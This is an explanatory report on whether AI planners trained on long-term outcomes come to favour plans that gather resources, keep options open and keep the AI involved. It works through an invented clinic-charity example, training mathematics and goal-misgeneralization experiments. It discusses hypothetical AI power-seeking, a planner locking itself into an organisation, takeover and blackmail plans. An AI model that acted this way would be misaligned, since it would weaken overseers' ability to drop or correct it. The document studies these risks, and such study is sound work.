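# Do AI planners trained on long-term success propose plans that gather resources, keep options open and keep the AI involved?

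## The planner, the person who chooses, and the three features in question

An AI planner is a system that only writes plans. A person gives it a goal, the planner returns several plans, and the person picks one and carries it out. This looks safer than an AI that acts on its own, because no plan is carried out unless a person chooses it. How much protection that choice gives depends on what the plans contain and what the person looks at when choosing.

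An invented charity wants clinics open in ten districts within three years. This stated goal is both what it asked the planner for and how it will compare plans. The planner offers two plans. Under the lean plan, which has a 50% chance of success, the charity rents a building, hires staff and opens each clinic as soon as the money for it comes in. Under the accumulating plan, which has a 60% chance, the charity first builds up a reserve fund, buys options on buildings (rights to take a building later at a price fixed now) and routes all patient scheduling through the planner's own software. In this example, both figures are correct.

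A charity that cares only about the stated goal should take the accumulating plan, and that alone is not a problem. The worry is that the way developers train a planner may lead it to include reserves, options and a role for itself more often, and in larger amounts, than ten clinics require.

### Where the training signal comes from

The training at issue is reinforcement learning. When the computing society ACM (2025) gave its Turing Award to the field's founders, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, it defined reward as a signal to an agent about the quality of its behaviour, and reinforcement learning as learning to behave more successfully given that signal. The system tries something and receives a number as its reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that whatever preceded a high number becomes more likely next time.

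In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with the field's two founders, Sutton described the feedback as a reward or penalty "rather than instructions about what you should have done". A planner that scores zero for a failed clinic programme does not learn from the score that the problem was a building permit in the third district. Barto said in the same interview that this creates a difficulty when consequences arrive long after the action, because it is unclear which action deserves the credit.

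The source of the number matters a good deal. In 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, described a spectrum from supervising the steps of a system's reasoning directly to supervising only its final results. One example was an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. In the outcome-based version, developers train the adviser on business returns or some other long-term measure, so it learns actions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, the adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools. Ought also sketched a mixture, in which the adviser imitates actions that people chose in advance and a predictor of long-term results picks among those that look about equally good.

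The process-based adviser learns from two kinds of signal. The first is imitation, in which the system learns to reproduce what human planners wrote, without any reward. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also counted training on human worked solutions as process-based. The second is foresight approval, in which the system proposes its own steps and an overseer rewards each one according to how good it looks, before anybody knows the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a remedy for some failures of ordinary reinforcement learning, and they require that the approval not depend on observing what the action led to. A planner trained with foresight approval can go beyond anything in the human record, as long as the overseer can see why its steps are good.

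For the charity, imitation would mean training the planner on an archive of earlier health programmes. Under foresight approval, an experienced programme director would grade each proposed step. Under outcome training, somebody would wait, count the open clinics and reward the planner if there were ten.

Nobody is likely to wait three years for each such count. Ought called outcome data for long tasks "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. A planner trained on outcomes would probably learn from simulations or shorter tasks, then apply the same habits to the clinics.

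*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation of something close to Ought's adviser, in which language models do the buying for a produce wholesaler over 90 days. The models' choices have slow effects. For example, a customer who receives a short delivery orders less for weeks afterwards. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 65,235 recorded actions from 44 high-profit runs. When the model continued from day 60 of a recorded run, it stopped early in 17 of 24 attempts because of formatting errors, misused tools or overlong output, and it never beat the recorded run's profit.

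They then tried outcome training on a different model. Starting from a recorded morning late in the quarter, the model played out the remaining days four times. Each attempt scored 1 if it finished properly with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise, and every decision in the attempt received that same score. On a business the model had never seen, the trained version earned $1,489 more a quarter than the untrained one, with a standard error of $1,133, so the extra profit may be noise. Its conduct changed more clearly. It withdrew its protection of customers against shortfalls 1.0 times a quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained version.

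This is weak evidence about which training signal works better, because the two models differed and the recordings lacked the reasoning behind the actions. The buyer also carries out its own decisions, unlike a planner. But the experiment is a concrete example of outcome training, in which the signal for weeks of choices was a single digit at the end.

Rewarding only the result leaves the steps largely unexamined, and Uesato and colleagues measured how much this can matter on school mathematics problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time, and one trained to imitate human solutions did so 22.3% of the time. Among the solutions with correct answers, human annotators found a mistaken step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The annotators disagreed enough that the ranges around those two figures overlap, and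 better versions of both methods made fewer mistakes. Still, two systems can succeed about equally often by taking different steps, and this report's question is about those steps.

### Why the same steps help with many goals

The argument for expecting particular steps predates language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The drives included resource acquisition and self-protection. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro restated the argument about resources, which is that most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes. The standard example is a robot that values only winning chess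 games. It would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Since nothing in its goal counts against theft, it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that achieving certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and concluded that these aims are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People feel no urge to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with most other things they want.

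Bostrom's argument about self-preservation applies to the charity's scheduling software. An agent with a future goal can often help achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it doesn't value its own survival. Likewise, a plan that brings the planner back in month eighteen may well do better than one that doesn't, because somebody will need to revise the plan by then.

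He also said that agents may do better to use what they have on the goal itself if they cannot easily acquire more resources or cannot turn them into something useful. The charity is in roughly this position, because it opens no new clinics during a year of fundraising and its deadline is three years away. In the example the reserve is worth the delay, but with a deadline of eighteen months it might not be.

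In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue them. The second does not follow from the first, because agents care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that supporting the fear that AI will disempower humanity requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it.

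For the question about planners, it is enough that some steps raise the chance of success and that training on success makes a system more inclined to propose them. The planner need not seek power over anyone, or even have goals in the sense Thorstad doubts. But Thorstad's distinction still applies. Even if a reserve would help the charity, we have to establish separately whether a planner proposes a larger reserve than the clinics need.

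### The three features, and how to measure excess

Resource-gathering covers any step in a plan that acquires money, data, access, computing power or authority. A charity that raises the money to buy a building before signing the contract is gathering resources, and nobody would object. A plan to collect the health records of every resident in the ten districts would be more troubling, because choosing where to put a clinic requires little more than knowing how many people live in each one.

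Option-keeping covers steps that keep many later courses of action possible. A lease with a break clause does this harmlessly. A plan might also advise the charity to make no binding promise to any district and to put the clinic money in a general fund that its managers can redirect at will. That keeps even more courses open, including several that provide no clinics. Bostrom's list has no separate entry for keeping options open. The idea became prominent through later formal work, which Thorstad discusses, on why many different goals might favour it.

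The third feature, AI involvement, covers steps that give the planner, or AI systems in general, a continuing role. This role matters little if the planner forecasts drug supplies each month and a clerk could take over with a spreadsheet. But if only the planner's software can read the appointment records, the charity cannot drop the planner without closing its clinics for a while, which gives whoever controls the software power over the charity.

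One step can have more than one of these features. The reserve fund is money, and it also keeps options open. The scheduling software gives an AI system both a role and patient data.

None of the three features is a fault in itself, so what matters is the amount beyond what the goal needs. Call this the excess. For resources, it is the amount in a plan minus the least held by any plan whose chance of success is about as high. Write r(p) for the resources that plan p holds, s(p) for its chance of success, and ε for a small tolerance that says how close counts as "about as high". Then

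excess(p) = r(p) − min { r(q) : s(q) ≥ s(p) − ε }

where q ranges over all the plans the charity could follow, including p. The excess is therefore never negative, and it is zero when no leaner plan does about as well. The same formula works for the other two features, with r counting, for instance, the tasks that depend on the planner. Money, data and authority have no common unit, so each needs its own calculation.

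To use invented figures, suppose the lean plan never holds more than $1 million at once, the accumulating plan holds $4 million, and a third plan would hold $3 million and succeed 59% of the time. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the accumulating plan, which succeeds 60% of the time, should be compared only with plans that succeed at least 58% of the time. If the third plan is the leanest of these, the accumulating plan's excess is $1 million. The $3 million difference from the lean plan is not the excess, because the lean plan succeeds only 50% of the time. If no plan leaner than the accumulating plan reached 58%, the excess would be zero, because the plan would need its whole reserve to keep its chance of success about as high.

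The excess also depends on the tolerance, ε. At ten points, the lean plan does count as comparable, and the excess becomes $3 million. At zero, almost any hoard can pass as necessary. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps acquiring resources to check and recheck the count. Each check slightly raises the probability that there are 32, so with zero tolerance every check would count as necessary. There is no uniquely correct value of ε, and anyone who reports an excess should say which value they used.

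The 60% also applies to the accumulating plan as a whole, so it does not show which parts added the extra ten points. The reserve and the building options might account for all of them. In that case, the same plan with a paper appointment book instead of the scheduling software would also reach 60%, and the software would be excess AI involvement even if the reserve was the right size. The charity cannot work this out from the two plans it has. It would need to know about the version with the appointment book, which the planner may not have offered.

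A plan with low excess can still be unacceptable. If the charity could reach a 60% chance only by taking control of the districts' health budgets, the excess authority would be zero, but many people would still prefer the plan with the 50% chance.

For these reasons, a reserve fund in a plan does not by itself show that the planner is hoarding. Sensible people hold reserves, and holding too little can be expensive. The outcome-trained buyer studied by Bansal and colleagues kept on average 0.89 days' worth of stock while its suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver, and it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The researchers think this was partly because its instructions capped stock. A somewhat larger buffer would probably have served the business better.

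We also can't tell from a reserve which training signal produced it. A planner that imitates human plans will propose reserves because charities' own plans contain them, and one trained by foresight approval will propose them if its overseer likes prudence. Evidence against outcome training would have to show more excess in the plans of planners rewarded for success than in those of planners that have the same goals and differ only in their training signal. The open questions are whether outcome training favours plans that accumulate more than ten clinics need, and whether the charity would notice when it chooses by the chance that ten clinics open on time.

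## How a reward for final success favours particular early steps

Suppose a developer trains the charity's planner in a simulator of clinic programmes. The planner writes 100 plans for the same goal. The plans differ because it draws each step at random, using the probabilities it currently gives to the possible steps. Twenty plans accumulate first and eighty are lean. The simulator runs each plan and returns 1 if ten clinics open on time and 0 otherwise. With the chances of success from the earlier example, about 12 of the 20 accumulating plans succeed (60%), and about 40 of the 80 lean ones (50%).

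### From a digit at the end to a habit at the start

The difficulty Barto described, of telling which action deserves the credit, has a name: credit assignment. Some common methods for training language models hardly attempt it and give every step in an attempt the same credit. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for one of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, an attempt with reward r gets the score

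(r − p) / √(p(1 − p))

and this one score multiplies the adjustment for every step in the attempt.

In the simulator 52 of the 100 plans succeed, so each success scores +0.96 and each failure −1.04. In a successful accumulating plan, the reserve fund, the hiring schedule and the wording of the opening sentence all get +0.96. Differences emerge only over many plans. The reserve fund averages +0.16 over twelve successes and eight failures, while opening clinics as the money comes in, as the lean plans do, averages −0.04. An opening sentence that is equally common in successes and failures averages zero. The planner therefore becomes more likely to propose a reserve, even if nobody knows why reserves helped.

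Such averages are unreliable in small batches. With only 20 accumulating plans, the lean plans would look better by chance in roughly one batch in five. A simulator can run thousands of batches, but a planner trained on a few dozen real programmes might learn a habit that never helped.

Steps that always appear together receive the same credit. If all twenty accumulating plans include both the reserve fund and the planner's scheduling software, the software also averages +0.16, even if it contributes nothing. Training can separate the two only if the planner sometimes writes a plan with a reserve fund and a paper appointment book instead of the software. This is one way training can increase AI involvement without raising the chance of success.

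*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated rounds of GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 raise a model's chance of success above its starting level. The proof does not show which steps the model takes to succeed.

### Why the horizon matters

Developers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

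The effect appears if each clinic in the example instead earns a reward of 1 in the year it opens. Suppose the lean plan opens one clinic a year for three years, while the accumulating plan opens none in the first year and two in each of the next two. With a yearly discount factor γ, the lean plan's return is 1 + γ + γ² and the accumulating plan's is 2γ + 2γ². The accumulating plan has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.9 it returns 3.42 and the lean plan returns 2.71, while at γ = 0.5 it returns 1.5 and the lean plan returns 1.75.

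Which plan scores higher also depends on when the developer stops counting clinics. After one year, the lean plan has opened a clinic and the accumulating plan has not. After two years they are level, and any discount favours the lean plan because its first clinic opened sooner. The accumulating plan pulls ahead only in the third year. Even with the same charity and simulator, scoring plans after one year would train the planner not to build reserves, while scoring them after three years would train it to build them.

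### How large the shift is

Reward is usually not the only thing in the training objective. Developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, maximising reward without such a penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each plan y it takes the logarithm of the new probability π(y) divided by the old probability π₀(y), then averages over the plans the new model writes. A number β sets the weight of the penalty, and training tries to maximise

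Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where r(y) is the average reward for plan y. With rewards of 0 and 1, that average is simply the plan's chance of success.

*EXACT* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution, which it credits to work by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so one adds a term λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each plan to zero:

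r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging shows that log[π(y) / π₀(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every plan. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). The result is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory.

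When we compare two kinds of plan, Z cancels. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. The planner starts with 20% accumulating plans, or odds of 0.25, and the gap in success is 0.10. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is e² or about 7.4, and the share of accumulating plans rises to about 65%. If β is 0.02, the multiplier is e⁵ or about 148, and the share rises to about 97%, so lean plans become rare even though the charity might hardly notice a difference of ten percentage points in success.

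Now let the reward also count what accumulation costs, by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every accumulating plan.

| Cost counted in the reward | Remaining gap | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 65% | 97% |
| 0.05 | +0.05 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.12 | −0.02 | 14% | 8% |

A cost of 0.12 reverses the result: with the same weak drift penalty, the figure falls from 97% to about 8%. So the effect appears only if the reward leaves out the feature's cost, or counts less of it than the feature adds in success. A count of open clinics leaves out much of that cost. An oversized reserve lowers the count only if it makes clinics late, and the charity's inability to drop the planner's software does not lower it at all.

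*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that can call external tools while solving problems. When the reward depended only on a correct answer, the models' tool use rose by 65% during training. When the researchers also rewarded efficient tool use, tool calls fell by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding only accuracy does not always lead to overuse, though. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with such a reward stayed near one tool call per problem.

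The result also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of its plans accumulated, training would still raise the share to about 60% at β = 0.02 with no cost counted. But a plan with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so as β shrinks, probability concentrates on the best-scoring plans that the starting model could already write.

Discounting weakens the shift toward accumulating plans even when both plans finish on the same day. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a reward three years away counts for about 16% of its full value, so the gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.016. At β = 0.02, the share of accumulating plans then rises to about 35% instead of 97%.

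The same formula applies to single steps. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the version for a sequence of decisions, in which the exponent contains the step's advantage, which is the expected discounted return after taking that step, net of later drift penalties, minus the value of the position before it. The planner's first line, "open a reserve account", therefore becomes more or less likely depending on how it affects the clinic count three years later.

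These shares describe the best solution to the training objective, which a real training run only approximates. They also depend on the assumed gap of 0.10. Whether gathering resources raises the chance of success on most tasks is a separate question.

### Needed steps, unpenalised excess and habits

A trained planner may propose a reserve for three quite different reasons.

The reserve may be needed. Then the excess is zero, and training has found the plan the charity ought to want.

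The reserve may be larger than needed because nothing in the reward discourages the surplus. In the earlier example, the plan with $4 million succeeded only one percentage point more often than the plan with $3 million, so the fourth million counted as excess. The formula still favours the larger reserve. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 1.65, so if the two plans were equally common at the start, training would raise the larger reserve's share from 50% to about 62%. Subtracting 0.01 from the reward for plans that include the fourth million would remove the preference. Surplus that adds nothing to success, and is not correlated with anything that does, keeps its starting share under outcome training.

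The planner may instead include the reserve out of habit, having learned to do so on goals where reserves helped, even though it does not help here. The formula cannot produce this habit when applied to each goal separately, because a useless reserve does not make a plan more likely to succeed. But the same network writes the plans for every goal, so an adjustment that makes reserves more likely in plans for clinic programmes may also make them more likely in a plan for a village fête.

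These cases need different tests. If a plan needs a reserve, removing it lowers the chance of success. If the planner gathers a surplus because training left out a cost, the surplus should shrink when the developer retrains the planner with that cost included. The developer can detect a habit of building reserves only by trying goals for which a reserve is useless.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a test of the last kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* studies systems that stay competent in a new setting but act as if they had a different goal. In one experiment, a small game-playing network moved through a maze with keys and chests. It picked up a key by walking over it, and opening a chest used up one key. The network received a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys.

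In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every one was a good strategy. The researchers trained the network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a discount factor of 0.999. They then gave it mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no use. The network still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The extra keys gained it nothing, and the delay lowered its return because of the discount. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

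The researchers suggest that the network learned to collect keys partly because keys appear more often than opened chests, which makes them easier to learn from. This is a clear case of resource-gathering that continued after it stopped being useful, although the network was tiny by current standards and took actions itself instead of writing plans for a person.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with more extreme numbers. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They point out that even a system that cares only about chests has reason to collect some keys early, because a short detour for several keys makes sense if it delays the next chest slightly and speeds up the later ones enough. To detect collecting beyond that, they tracked how many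 keys the network carried, since it could use at most three in the test mazes.

They also varied the share of training mazes where surplus keys are useless. Under ordinary training, the habit persisted until such mazes made up about 10% of the total. To help explain this, they prove that a system that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as trained if the cases that reveal the wrong goal are rarer than the small shortfall from perfection that training tolerates. For planners, this suggests that training on a few goals for which reserves are useless may not be enough to prevent a habit of gathering them.

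The proposed remedy is to have a second system keep choosing the mazes on which the network falls furthest short of the best possible score. When this system could calculate the best score exactly, the method prevented the habit at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, on the keys and chests task the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training. Developers of planners would also have to estimate, because nobody can calculate the best possible score for a clinic programme.

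More varied training also helped in a related game, in which a network learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin was always there. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced that result in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then trained a network with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level. That network then found coins anywhere in the level.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, produced a comparable habit in a language model. They trained it on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where it does not, and rewarded only correct final answers. In one version, every factual question carried a meaningless label that looked like a web index entry. When the researchers later added the label to school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label.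 Its accuracy was about the same either way (83.0% and 84.4%), so scoring only the answers would barely have revealed the useless searches.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the searches without reducing accuracy. Equivalent labels on the mathematics problems produced little or no useless programming, apparently because the model had never learned to use its programming tool well. If planners are similar, those that have learned to use reserves successfully are the most likely to propose them when they aren't needed.

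### When the reward counts the means

In all these experiments the useless behaviour earned nothing by itself. A preference for reserves can also come from the reward itself, when the people who supply the reward approve of reserves because they expect reserves to lead to clinics. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how badly this can go, using an example with three positions. The ordinary position has a reward of 0, the means has a reward of −1, and the end, which the means leads to, has a large reward M. After reaching the end, the system returns to the ordinary position and usually stays there for a long time.

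The best policy is to pass through the means and collect M as often as possible. But suppose the reward is slightly wrong and gives the means M/20 instead of −1. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the system now scores best by staying at the means forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. For the charity, this would be a planner that raises funds indefinitely and never opens a clinic.

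A reward that counts only open clinics avoids this mistake, because the planner gets no reward for the fund itself. Foresight approval is more prone to it, because a programme director who grades each step in advance will find it hard to avoid grading it by what it seems likely to lead to.

### From keys to resources in general

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that training on many long tasks could have the same effect with money and authority as the maze had with keys. It reasons that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that are consistently associated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on them could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring resources, even if the reward is correct on every task.

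The authors expect that training systems directly on tasks such as running a large organisation will make them more likely to have broad goals, which apply over long periods or at large scales. Broad goals make larger intermediate steps useful. For example, a system that only has to fetch coffee benefits from staying in operation until the coffee arrives, while one with a ten-year goal benefits from doing so for ten years.

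Ngo and his co-authors accept that training on a wider range of tasks would break many accidental links between a feature and reward, as it did for the coins. Resources are a harder case, because more variety may only add tasks on which resources help. To break the link, developers would have to include enough tasks on which gathering resources is pointless or counterproductive. Ngo and his co-authors also doubt that negative feedback would easily fix this, since power-seeking often leads to useful results and supervisors may end up rewarding the forms they fail to notice. For example, a planner penalised for proposing a "reserve fund" might propose the same money as a "contingency grant".

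Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, asks why a system would learn to pursue resources rather than the goal its developers intended, since both go along with reward in training. The keys and chests experiment only partly answers this. The network learned the more frequent signal, but a language model can read the words "open ten clinics" and may find the intended goal much easier to learn than the network did. Ngo and his co-authors present their argument as a hypothesis, and in their pages on resources they do not measure how often systems learn to pursue them.

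In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, so a system trained on reward need not come to seek reward, as people often assume in such arguments. Somebody who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to have the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and most of those thoughts were not about pleasure. Likewise, an AI rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at recognising and picking up rubbish, but it does not follow that it would rather press the button that delivers the reward. People, too, mostly pursue things other than reproductive success, even though evolution selected for it.

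Turner limits the argument to methods that directly reinforce what the system did, as the clinic simulator does. One reader commented on the essay that deep reinforcement learning does typically search for policies that achieve high reward, and doubted the particular exceptions Turner described. Turner agrees that training selects for reward, but adds that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting systems that reach the goal also selects systems that reach red objects.

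For the charity, this means that the planner need not have a high score as its goal, and that training will not strengthen a seizure of the districts' health budgets if the planner never proposes one in training. But the planner need not have opening clinics as its goal either. If reserves accompanied success in nearly every simulated programme, training would reward both a planner that builds reserves to open clinics and one that builds reserves whatever the goal.

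## The argument that most plans for hard tasks gather power

In the clinic example, accumulating reserves first raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. That figure is invented, but it matters because outcome training would not favour reserves if they didn't make success more likely. Several writers on AI risk argue that such an advantage is normal for hard tasks, and that it comes from the tasks themselves, so it would show up in the plans of almost any AI.

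### An oracle asked for a cure for cancer

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, published a version of the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), which paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They discuss an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose developers have done what they can to make it honest. Someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer.

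Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. His argument about the list has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Very few of the plans work.
2. Most of the plans that might work acquire resources, because doing anything difficult takes power.
3. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values. Those values take a long description, whereas "do whatever gets results" takes a short one.
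4. Most working plans are therefore harmful, and a search for a plan that works will probably find a harmful one.

The argument doesn't assume that the oracle wants anything or can act. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

Few people would dispute that most plans fail. The claim about resources is less well supported, since Wentworth defends it mainly by remarking that you need power to do things. Any plan to cure cancer needs laboratories, patients and money, but this shows only that working plans need some resources, not that plans work better when they gather more than they need. The claim about human values is stronger than the charity's case requires, because an oversized reserve is excess even if the charity raises the money honestly.

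Arnold thinks it is slightly too optimistic for a researcher to rely on inspecting the plans and rejecting the unfriendly ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth adds that he expects the harmful plans that work to vastly outnumber the good ones, whereas people picture an oracle producing 100 plans of which perhaps half are reasonable. Arnold suspects that training the oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans might just teach it to make harmful plans seem reasonable.

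Readers disagreed in the comments about how much the rarity of good plans matters. One pointed out that singling out a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits, or seven yes-or-no answers that each halve the field, while singling out one in ten billion takes only 33. Developers could train a model to imitate people's judgements of plans and use it to supply the reward. Another reader replied that if one plan in 100 million is good and judging each takes ten hours, finding a single good example would take about 100,000 years. The first reader answered that developers don't have to wait for a good example, because people can say which of two bad plans is closer to good.

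Mistakes in judging plans are harder to overcome. Suppose a reviewer passes only one in a million harmful plans. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, about 10,000 good plans get through for every harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰, then 10⁴⁴ harmful plans get through for every good one. Requiring approval from nine such reviewers would solve even this problem if their mistakes were independent, but reviewers who miss the same things pass the same harmful plans. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice the relevant features at all.

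### A random plan that succeeds

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the argument in terms of probability in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines listing all possible plans in some formal language and randomly drawing one that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast emulation of a human brain on a computer. Shorter plans are more likely to be drawn. Bensinger claims that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone.

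Bensinger gives three reasons. First, a task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would also make many other dangerous things possible. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. Third, people are both a resource and a potential threat, since our bodies, food and air are usable materials and we might build a rival AI. He concludes that the danger lies in "the task itself", although he allows that some successful plans are harmless.

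This danger remains even if a person carries out the plan. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger notes that an AI can act through people who do physical work for it, and that they may not understand what the steps lead to.

To get the odds that a successful plan accumulates, we multiply the odds for plans in general by the ratio of the accumulating plans' success rate to the lean plans'. For the charity, the odds start at 0.25 and the ratio is 60% to 50%, or 1.2, so accumulating plans make up 20% of all plans and only 23% of successful ones. If a task were so hard that lean plans succeeded once in a thousand tries and accumulating plans once in ten, the ratio would be 100, and the share would rise from the same 20% to 96%. Bensinger's claim is plausible for tasks where plans that do not first gain a lot of power almost always fail, but opening ten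 clinics is not such a task.

Whether most plans gather power also depends on the probabilities assigned to plans at the start. One of Arnold's readers observed that "most" has no definite meaning for an infinite set without such probabilities. Another pointed out that for every short plan such as "build a powerful AI and let it deal with the problem", there is a very long plan that lists everything the AI would do. Wentworth's claim is therefore safer if limited to simple plans.

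How much power a plan needs to gather also depends on the form of the answer. Suppose the oracle can only specify a chemical mixture for doctors to inject into patients. The mixture could contain tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, but a huge number of parts would have to fit together, and an ordinary drug is far simpler. If the oracle instead writes a program to run on a server, the program must gain considerable influence before it can treat anyone. A plan for the charity falls in between, because its staff can already rent a building and the simplest plans start with that.

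### Where the argument starts to hold

Richard Ngo, whom Arnold and Wentworth had hoped to persuade, replied by applying the same argument to other tasks. He replaced curing cancer with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and so on, up to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and Ngo thought it probably fails for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. But the reasoning is the same in every version, so something else has to explain why it would hold for curing cancer, as it does for taking over the galaxy, when it fails for chess.

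One reader suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another reader proposed a more practical test, which is whether it is easier to solve the problem directly with what you have or to gain power first. For example, if the charity already had the money for ten clinics, raising more would only delay them.

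Ngo's third example is no longer hypothetical, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. These results show that a task can be extremely hard without requiring an answer that gathers power. A proof is a series of statements that a reader or a program can check one at a time, and none of them is an action such as moving money or signing a contract. So isolation can keep the answer harmless even when the task is very hard. The results are much weaker evidence about tasks in companies or clinics, where the answer is a set of instructions for changing the world, and they don't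 show what resources an AI might try to obtain while it looks for a proof.

Isolation also depends on how people set the task. A chess program can only output legal moves, but one reader imagined an oracle that knows about the wider world and looks for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It might advise the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, to hint that the player knows about an affair. Ngo agreed that systems more capable of such scheming would do better at the tasks, but he argued that a system can do a task very well without scheming, so selecting for good performance need not produce it.

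The training formula supports him where ordinary methods already work. If honest chess wins 99.9% of the time, blackmail can add at most 0.001 to the chance of success. With a drift penalty of β = 0.02, that gain multiplies the odds of a blackmail plan by at most about 1.05. The pressure toward such plans is strong only where honest plans often fail.

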